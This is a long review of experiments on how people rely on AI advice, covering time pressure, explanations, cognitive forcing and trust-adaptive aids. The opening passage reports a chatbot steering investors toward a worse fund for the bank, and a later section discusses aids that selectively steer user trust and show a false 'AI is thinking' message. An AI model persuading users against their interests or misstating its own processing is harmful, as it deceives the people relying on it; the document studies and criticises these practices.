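Thinking would have worked in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period, and the two providers' funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. If *x* is the amount paid in each period, *β* the purchase fee and *α* the final percentage, then

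final value = (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × growth of the index

The investment grows at the same rate with both providers, so the better choice is the same whatever the index does. Suppose one provider charges €1 per purchase and 2% at the end, and the other charges €2 and 1%. Before growth, someone who invests €50 each time keeps €48.02 of each purchase with the first (49 × 0.98) and €47.52 with the second (48 × 0.99), so the first is better. For someone who invests €150, the second is better, at €146.52 against €146.02. The two are equal at €100. Investors don't have to predict the market or decide how much risk to take to make this choice.

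When Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote the better provider, it raised the share of people choosing that provider by 23.6 percentage points. When told to promote the worse one, it lowered that share by even more. Disclosing the bank's interest weakened neither effect. They cite a similar result by Salvi and colleagues, who found that labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce how well a persuasive chatbot sold them.

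The bank's chatbot had more influence than human advisers who earned a commission for promoting a provider. It led about 10 percentage points more people to the better provider and about 14 points more to the worse one. In a further test, people who said they worked as financial advisers narrowed this gap but did not close it. Human advisers and the chatbot used similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees, and exchanged a similar number of messages with investors. However, an AI model used to assess the transcripts rated the chatbot's arguments as more persuasive, and these ratings accounted for a considerable part of the difference in influence.

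The sums above are easy once someone has set them up, but participants had to realise that the index didn't matter and that their own investment did. Many of them may have found checking difficult, not just tedious. Talking to the chatbot can also feel like checking. Someone who asks it why a provider is cheaper and gets a fluent answer about fees has put in effort and received reasons, but only from the source she was supposed to be checking. She may therefore believe she has been careful, even though her reliance looks careless to others.

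### More at stake, less time

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) put the same people under different kinds of pressure. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's opinion and judged again. They earned 50 cents for a right answer. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one, which raised the gap between right and wrong answers from 50 cents to $1.30. For others, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

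With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, so they clearly cared about the money. But the extra time brought no consistent benefit. People who saw the AI's opinion without an explanation kept right answers against wrong advice about 6% less often. Higher stakes can make people try harder without making them better at the task, and people spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing, so a calculating person who knew this would not have spent the extra time.

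The deadline cut the average time per review from about 30 seconds to about 20, and accuracy fell slightly. When the AI gave a written explanation, time pressure made people less likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to keep their own correct answers. One participant admitted to just going along with the AI on the timed reviews. Hurrying was reasonable even though, as Haduong and Smith note, people had time to spare. If they had kept to an average of 30 seconds, many decisions would have overrun the limit.

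Unexpectedly, participants who trusted this particular AI more were less likely to switch to right advice and more likely to resist wrong advice. This conflicts with the results for dermatologists. The measurements were noisy, though. Participants saw only four reviews with right advice and four with wrong advice under each kind of pressure, so each rate for each person was based on about two cases.

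Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave participants puzzles they could solve. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a clock with a "recommended" time of one minute per alien, though people could take longer.

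In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. When the AI's recommendation appeared with the puzzle, they accepted poor recommendations 56% of the time with the clock and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either entirely with the clock or entirely without it. This time, the clock clearly increased over-reliance on recommendations that appeared with the puzzle.

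That increase may not have been a mistake, since a calculating person who is short of time would accept some poor recommendations to work faster. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation at once accepted poor recommendations more often than those who had to answer first, but they were faster and about equally accurate overall.

The first experiment also gives weak evidence of habit. People who began without the clock worked faster once it appeared and stayed fast after it was removed. If the clock had only made time more valuable, they should have slowed down again, but they had also had more practice by then, which could explain their speed. In both experiments, people who over-relied on the AI early tended to do so later, which could reflect stable trust, a stable dislike of effort or a method they had settled on.

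Shaw and Nave also tested a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. People did not open the chatbot more often with the limit (50% of puzzles) than without it (54%). Typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, so a deadline makes both thinking and asking harder. The limit mainly made people less likely to correct the chatbot. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points less than without the limit. Time pressure should therefore increase reliance most where advice appears without people asking for it.

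### People who would rather not decide

Some people dislike making decisions even when they have plenty of time. Psychologists call the habit of leaving decisions to others buck-passing. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this habit in 810 volunteers, who then judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, they could reveal ChatGPT's answer and then its explanation. Six of the ten answers were correct.

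People with high buck-passing scores looked at the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for low scorers. The high scorers also spent less time on the explanations and said they had relied more on the AI. People who described themselves as careful decision-makers spent longer on the explanations. These differences hardly affected accuracy, with low scorers judging 71% of statements correctly and high scorers 68%.

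When the AI was wrong, people judged 23% of statements correctly if they had looked at its verdict and 57% if they had not. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. People probably looked when they were unsure, so these figures exaggerate the harm of seeing a wrong verdict and understate the benefit of seeing a right one. Mei and colleagues asked participants to imagine preparing a leaflet on children's health but did not vary the stakes, so we can't tell from the study whether buck-passers would take more care if the stakes were higher.

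We also can't tell from a high score why someone passes decisions to others. A person might agree with the questionnaire statement "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" because she finds deciding tiring, because she trusts experts, or because she has noticed that better-informed people make better decisions.

How often people consulted an AI varied more between tasks than with payment. They asked the AI about nine in ten film questions, half of the puzzles and three in ten food statements. We would expect this order if people calculated when to consult the AI, because they know least about the film details and most about food. The comparison is loose, however, because Mei and colleagues also warned their participants that the AI might be wrong.

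### Costly thinking or trust?

People respond only partly to stakes. They rejected wrong advice twice as often when Shaw and Nave added money and feedback, and they worked longer when Haduong and Smith threatened to take money away. Neither should have happened if trust had fully replaced thought. But people also asked for free advice less often when more money depended on the answer. A person who only calculated would not do this, and she would be warier than people are of a chatbot whose owner profits from her choice.

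A partial response is consistent with the view that trust takes over where calculation stops, because higher stakes would move the point at which people stop calculating. This is only weak support, since the view doesn't predict how far that point should move and would have fitted a response of almost any size. Also, lottery tickets aside, none of these experiments put more than about $1.50 on a single answer, so a participant who trusted the AI had little reason to check it.

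Changing the stakes alone can't show why someone doesn't check an AI's answer. Suppose that Ann finds thinking tiring and Ben trusts the AI, and that both accept its answer to a puzzle worth $5. If the stakes are raised, both may still accept the answer without checking. They should respond differently if checking becomes easier. An experimenter could first let everyone learn from practice that the AI is right 80% of the time, and then offer to reveal the right answer for 10 cents and a single click. With a 20% chance of error, the check is worth up to $1. Ann should buy it because it spares her the thinking, but Ben still won't if he trusts the AI without considering whether it might be wrong.

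Ben might also just be in the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. To test for this, the experimenter could offer the same check on answers from a printed list that is also right 80% of the time:

| Why the person accepts advice | Checks the AI by solving the puzzle | Buys a check on the AI | Buys a check on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is tiring | rarely | usually | usually |
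| Trusts the AI | rarely | rarely | usually |
| Accepts advice out of habit | rarely | rarely | rarely |

Some participants might still believe that the AI was more accurate than the list, so the experimenter would also pay them for good estimates of each source's accuracy. The experimenter would then vary the price of the click to measure trust in dollars. If Ben considers both sources equally accurate but pays up to 90 cents to check the list and only 20 cents to check the AI, his trust in the AI is worth 70 cents to him on a $5 decision. Repeating the offer with $50 at stake would show whether that amount grows in proportion to the stakes or whether Ben starts to check at some point.

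## When explanations help and when they do not

In the experiment proposed for Ann and Ben, a click reveals the right answer. Real decision aids can't offer that, because an aid with access to the right answer would already give it as its advice. Designers usually offer an explanation instead, hoping that people who understand why a model gives its advice will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

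QCancer might list the man's age, his abdominal pain and his recent weight loss as the factors that raised his risk to 10%. If the doctor knows he has not lost weight, she has found a typing error and can disregard the figure. If the list is accurate, she still cannot tell from it whether 10% is right.

On the calculation view, she will read an explanation only if it lets her check the advice with little effort. If trust influences her independently of calculation, a sensible-looking list may make her more comfortable with QCancer and more likely to follow it, whether or not the figure is right. If trust takes over where calculation stops, the list should help her judge the advice if she can check its contents, and otherwise should mostly reassure her.

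### Checking a path through a maze

By 2023, many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations took too much effort to use. For example, reading an AI's argument about a comprehension question takes about as long as reading the passage and answering the question. In their account, a version of the calculation view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task.

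They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies had found it about as often without help. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could spot the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then solved mazes without it.

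The five experiments had 731 participants in all. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effects as estimates from a statistical model, not as percentages. The table converts them on the assumption that they are differences in log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes. It shows how many people would accept a wrong answer after each change if half of them had accepted it before:

| Change | Mazes | Would accept a wrong answer | Margin of error |
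|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added | easy | 46% | 10% to 84% |
| Highlighted path added | medium | 29% | 11% to 58% |
| Highlighted path added | hard | 15% | 6% to 29% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | medium | 16% | 6% to 36% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | hard | 16% | 7% to 33% |
| 50 cents for a right answer instead of 1 cent | hard | 28% | 19% to 40% |

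The highlighted path clearly helped in hard mazes, where tracing a line is much quicker than searching for a way out. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that it would make no difference in easy mazes and conclude that it didn't, but the margin of error is so wide that the path could have helped or harmed a great deal.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but helped no more than giving no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference probably comes from the effort of using it. The written directions did not increase over-reliance either, which counts against the idea that people trust an aid more just because it offers an explanation.

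In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this had about 45 opportunities to accept a wrong answer, and none of them did. However, software that can detect when the line goes through a wall can also reject the wrong answer without a person's help.

The bonus had roughly the effect it would have on someone who weighs the value of a check against the time it takes. Participants in most of the experiments earned about $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. If they had learned in practice that the AI was wrong one time in five, a check was worth 0.2 cents at the low bonus, equivalent to less than a second of their time, and 10 cents at the high bonus, equivalent to 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is long enough to trace a line but perhaps not to solve a large maze, so the bonus should have mattered most to people who could see the path, but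 the published figure averages people who could see it and people who could not. Showing the path had a larger effect in this experiment than multiplying the bonus by fifty.

In the last experiment, 76 people chose between the AI's answer alone with 100 credits and its answer with an explanation but fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find what the explanation was worth to each person. Participants gave up about 19 more credits, or roughly two cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also valued the path more in medium mazes than in easy ones. This shows they wanted the help, though perhaps to save effort rather than to catch mistakes.

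These experiments can't show whether trust matters too, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them to exclude its influence. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", reminded people they could reject them, and gave no figure for the AI's accuracy.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) adds detail to the cost-benefit idea by modelling people as choosing among several ways of reading an explanation, weighing the chance of being right against the time each takes. The model matched the answers of 340 participants better than standard machine-learning models. But participants had to predict what the AI would say, and a person can correctly predict an AI's wrong answer without realising it is wrong.

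### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, made the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compared useful explanations to solutions to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long time to colour a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. On this argument, it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

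A maze path passes this test, although checking it doesn't always settle whether an exit is reachable. A path that avoids every wall proves that one is. If the path crosses a wall, the AI has failed to find a way out, but there may still be one.

A model that judges whether a film review is favourable might highlight the words that influenced it most, such as "brilliant" and "wasted". The reader can see what affected the model's judgement but still has to read the review to know whether the critic liked the film. Bansal and colleagues found that showing people such highlights helped them no more than showing them the model's confidence.

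Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such an improvement, and in those three, people did just as well using the AI without its explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

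The best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments with professionals doing familiar work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens factory workers inspect pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists inspect chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score for each picture. Half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score.

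| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Accuracy here is the average of two scores, one for pictures with a fault and one for pictures without. The AI alone scored 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both settings, people who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI, and people who saw only the AI's score for each picture did worse.

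The factory workers became better at telling right advice from wrong, and took no longer to decide. The radiologists followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, though the increase when it was wrong may be due to chance. The heatmap seems to have persuaded them more than it helped them check the advice. They were still more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right. The gain came from raising fewer false alarms, since they found 90.4% of the lesions with or without the heatmap.

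Fok and Weld put heatmaps of this kind among the explanations that don't allow checking, so they would not have predicted the factory result from the type of explanation alone. The task helps explain the result. A factory worker had a picture of a faultless product beside the one under inspection, so when a heatmap marked one corner, she could compare that corner in both and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person and the task as well as the explanation.

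Changing the format of an explanation can also make it easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for errors in a language model's reasoning. They identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time when they could explore the reasoning as an interactive graph, and 66.1% when they read it as ordinary text. But checking was their whole task, so the experiment can't show how many people would check if they could just accept the answer.

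### Explanations that people skip

Many people may not bother to study an AI's explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted which students would drop out. As in *Not All Trust is the Same*, they could change their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw which facts about the student had influenced the prediction, shown as highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

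In one round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that was clearly wrong. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. This figure makes people look more careless than they were, because the instruction appeared with the easiest student, when everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them.

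People spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is sensible because participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI's 73%, so if their errors were independent, checking the AI's answer would catch an error in about 16% of cases where they agreed and 41% of cases where they disagreed. Participants also did no worse when they decided quickly.

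When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Text explanations, bar charts and highlights all contained the same kind of information, but compared with no explanation, text increased the odds of switching more than sixfold, bar charts increased them nearly fivefold, and highlights had no clear effect.

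The effect of the text depended on experience with AI. Among people who had not used AI before, those who read the text switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% of cases where it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. For people who had used AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons rest on small groups, and Spillner and colleagues made them only after the original study did not go as planned. Still, the inexperienced group behaved as the trust view predicts. A fluent paragraph seems to have convinced them, even though a list of facts about a student can't show whether she will drop out.

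### Trust and a shifted sense of responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how explanations might lead people into worse decisions. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, which meant that anyone who could not tell its good advice from its bad should have ignored it. Participants received no feedback.

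Over 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Afterwards they rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Participants who thought they understood the AI better also rated it as more competent and more responsible. Those who gave higher ratings for competence or responsibility made more switches from right to wrong. Among participants who gave the same ratings for competence and responsibility, those who thought they understood the AI better made fewer of these switches.

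Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have opposing effects, helping people notice errors but also increasing trust and shifting responsibility to the AI. The experiment supports this only weakly. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but not trust or the sense of responsibility, which participants rated after the task, when their behaviour could have shaped their ratings.

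The explanations had little effect on behaviour. The correlation between seeing them and making harmful switches was 0.105, which amounts to about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person and could easily be due to chance. The proposed effect through people's sense of understanding was even smaller, at about a tenth of a switch per person, because explanations only slightly increased that sense and it was only weakly related to harmful switches. People who felt they understood the AI also made more helpful switches, by almost exactly the same margin, so they may just have been more willing to change their answers.

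A shift in responsibility, if it is real, would also fit the calculation view. If the doctor expects the health service to blame QCancer for a missed cancer, she has less to lose from the mistake and less reason to check. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers to another person.

### Explanations compared with evidence

Users can check some advice against the material it came from. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the system was, and could open the two documents it had used. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Participants then chose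 whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people with explanations opened fewer documents. The explanations quoted the relevant passages, so these people may have been able to judge the verdicts about as well with less reading, rather than misplacing their trust.

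Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on the links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more in their study partly because the documents were on the same screen, which would fit the idea that small differences in effort matter. They also conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI critically. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group without the documents. "Do more research" was also an easy choice because nobody had to do the research.

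*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations provide, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself.

An explanation may also discourage people from looking at sources. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), an experiment on marking risky passages in AI answers, people viewed references about 12 times per 20 answers when colours alone marked the passages, and about 9 times when an explanation accompanied the colours. This comparison was exploratory, and people may have opened references without reading them.

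Warren and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more used the explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). This fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators watched automation less closely when they trusted it. But reading a document that contradicted the AI may also have lowered people's trust, which they rated afterwards.

The published correlations between trust and following the AI's verdicts can't all be right. The correlation is 0.425 across all participants, but −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups. For these figures to be consistent, the groups would have to differ greatly in both average trust and average agreement, but their averages were nearly the same. The minus signs may be misprints, but even without them the three figures would combine to about 0.3, not 0.425. *Enhancing Understanding of Language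 Models with Varied Explanations* also reports a correlation of 0.425, probably from the same experiment, so that result is less reliable than it looked and should not count as separate evidence.

### Why counting results is not enough

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Besides explanations, the interventions included second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Explanations based on examples or important features mostly had no explicit effect, while one kind that set out a chain of reasoning improved appropriate reliance.

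The count of positive and negative results depends on what one calls an intervention. Raees and Papangelis list the maze study as positive for its findings on effort and as negative because people relied too much on the AI in harder mazes, although a designer would not make a maze harder to help people.

Counting successful experiments also ignores how large each effect was and how precisely the researchers measured it. Suppose an explanation lowers the share of people who accept a certain wrong answer from 40% to 35%. An experiment with 100 people in each group would detect this only about one time in nine, so most such experiments would count as showing no effect. With 2,000 people in each group, about nine in ten would count as successes. An explanation that lowered the share from 40% to 20% would also count as one success, though it would prevent four times as many mistakes as the first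 explanation.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) notes that a meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of effects instead of counting them, also found little evidence that explanations improve decisions. An average effect close to zero could still include large benefits where checking is easy and some harm where it is not. For example, the effects on the factory workers and on the people without experience of AI in the drop-out study would partly cancel out.

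The benefit of explanations also depends on what researchers measure. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studies explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. As its title indicates, these explanations can make people better at the task themselves. Researchers would miss this benefit if they counted only how often people followed wrong advice.

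*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes calculating the most an explanation could help before testing it on people. As with Guo and colleagues' benchmark, this means comparing how well an ideal decision-maker would do with and without the explanation. If the highlighted words in a film review add nothing to what she could already work out from the review and the AI's answer, they can't improve her decisions. They might still help a real reader who is short of time by pointing her to the sentence that determines the answer. If the ideal decision-maker would gain a lot but real people gain nothing, the explanation contains something useful that they can't find or don't look for, and a designer could try to make it easier to use.

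## Designing aids for checking, comparison and warranted trust

If people skip an explanation or can't use it, a designer can change what they have to do before accepting the advice. The aid can also estimate whether it or the user is more likely to be right, respond to how much the user trusts it, or stop recommending an answer.

### Making people think first

Hospitals and airlines use checklists and compulsory pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt hasty judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures with AI advice. From photographs of meals, 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. For each replacement it suggested, it gave the reduction in carbohydrate and the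 similarity in taste.

Some participants saw this advice at once and others had no AI. The rest used one of three versions that forced them to think:

- on demand: the advice appeared only if they clicked a button
- update: they answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer
- wait: the advice appeared after 30 seconds

The three versions had similar effects, so the table combines them:

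| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing prevented a quarter of the copying but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals would alone have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. They had become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but at this error rate their losses when the AI was right nearly offset their gains when it was wrong.

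The calculation view can explain why answering first or waiting would help. Someone who has already worked out an answer has done most of the checking, and someone who has to wait 30 seconds can use that time to think without taking any longer. The view explains the on-demand version less well, since a button makes the advice only slightly harder to get.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that helped most, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). However, they didn't find the task more difficult, and they were almost as willing to use these versions often (3.62 compared with 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance). The evidence of dislike is mainly that people who liked their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could also mean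 that people who enjoy following advice both like an aid and copy its mistakes.

Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Spillner and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction made people accept more wrong predictions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

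In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested forcing questions on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, some answered both kinds of question, and some answered neither.

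People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group clearly differed from people who answered no questions. Users still rated the what-if questions as more helpful. According to a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, looking for assumptions made people less accurate. Open-minded thinkers were also less accurate in that analysis, so the signs of its estimates may be reversed.

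A warning takes less effort than a forcing question. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated diagnosis task. However, Peters and Scharlau's call for caution had little effect.

### Comparing the person with the aid

Forcing slows people down even when they should accept the advice. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to reserve forcing for cases where the person was more likely than the AI to be right. Participants predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts about their jobs and backgrounds.

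The software estimated a participant's chance of being right by modeling how she made decisions. She judged some sample cases, the software inferred rules from her answers, and she corrected the rules. For each new case, the software applied her rules to similar people with known incomes. If the rules were right for about eight in ten of them, it estimated her chance of being right at about 80%.

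Ma and colleagues used these estimates in three designs and compared them with showing only the AI's confidence. The results cover 289 people:

| Design | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.1% |
| AI alone | 70% |
| AI's advice with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances of being right displayed | 75.8% |
| Advice first if the AI is likelier to be right, otherwise the person answers first | 76.7% |
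| Advice hidden if the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the design that changed the order was clearly better than showing the AI's confidence, although the other two came close. People did better mostly because they followed wrong advice less often. The AI was sometimes right even when the person was more likely to be, and in those cases people whose design hid the advice did worse than people using the other two designs.

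People working alone were right in about 80% of the cases that the AI got right. By a rough calculation, both were therefore right in about 56% of all cases, only the AI in 14%, only the person in 16%, and neither in 14%. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would score 86%, so the best design achieved about a third of the possible gain over a person working alone. No estimate of people's chances of being right could achieve all of that gain.

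The displayed estimate gives people a figure for their own accuracy, which they usually lack. Erlei and colleagues had found that people used accuracy labels well to choose between AI systems but not to decide whether to use one at all. Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, 15 ignored the estimates, and 14 doubted that software could judge their ability. People also found this design and the one that changed the order more complex than seeing the AI's confidence.

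For a doctor using QCancer, the software would need data on many similar patients whose outcomes were known. It would also record where she tends to go wrong, and she might reasonably ask who else could see that record.

### Responding to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

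Doctors' trust ratings were related to what they did next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The published correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer range from 0.80 to 0.95, far above the 0.24 for dermatologists. This is partly because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. Trust would predict a single decision much less well. Participants had also just seen whether the AI was right, so a high trust rating may reflect the AI's recent accuracy, which a calculating person would also use.

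If a user's trust was 4 or lower, the aid added a few sentences supporting its advice. If her trust was above 8, it added a reason or two why the advice might be wrong, known as a counter-explanation. In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, these adjustments had large effects:

| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
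| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answer right when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Supporting explanations and counter-explanations also helped doctors, though each group had only 20 doctors. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate. In a separate test on science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance.

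The comparisons at low or high trust probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but the adjustments could change how much people trusted the AI later, and therefore which decisions counted as made at low or high trust. When the researchers counted every case in which the user and the AI disagreed, the gains were usually smaller.

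The aid also had to ask users to rate their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from each session's history, such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their best estimates correlated only 0.51 with users' ratings and often missed moments of high or low trust. Asking repeatedly would annoy a busy doctor, and she would rarely have a recent outcome to base her answer on.

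High trust may also be deserved. If an aid is nearly always right, a counter-explanation mostly gives users reasons to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust is less of a concern when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with how good the aid is.

### Is it acceptable to steer a user's trust?

A designer has to present advice in some order and with some amount of explanation, and any choice will influence people. Giving an over-confident doctor a true reason for doubt seems no worse than what a good colleague would do. The doctor can still make up her own mind, and she knows more than before.

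But a colleague doesn't usually choose which reasons to mention based on how much the doctor trusts him. If the aid leaves out the arguments against a diagnosis because her trust is low, she may think the case for it is strong. She can no longer treat the aid's explanations as fair summaries. Ma and colleagues' method raises a related problem. When the AI was more likely to be right, they deliberately showed its answer first to take advantage of people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

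Designs that tell users something false are harder to defend. To raise low trust, Srinivasan and Thomason showed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help. The waiting version in the meal experiment likewise said that the AI was processing the photograph. A countdown would have created the same pause without a false statement.

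The method's effects also depend on who uses it. A company that profits when customers follow its chatbot's advice could use it to reassure anyone who starts to doubt that advice. A company that fears being sued over wrong diagnoses might instead make doctors too cautious. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using their method to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the aid is modelling their trust.

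That seems necessary but not sufficient. Users should also be able to see the opposing reasons whenever they want, and someone other than the seller should check that the adjustments make decisions more accurate. Whether the method still works when users know the rule remains to be tested. It might, since the disclosure in the index-fund experiment did little to weaken the chatbot's influence. That would help honest designers, but it also means that disclosure may not protect people from dishonest ones.

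### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for changing what decision aids do. He imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most decision aids work that way.

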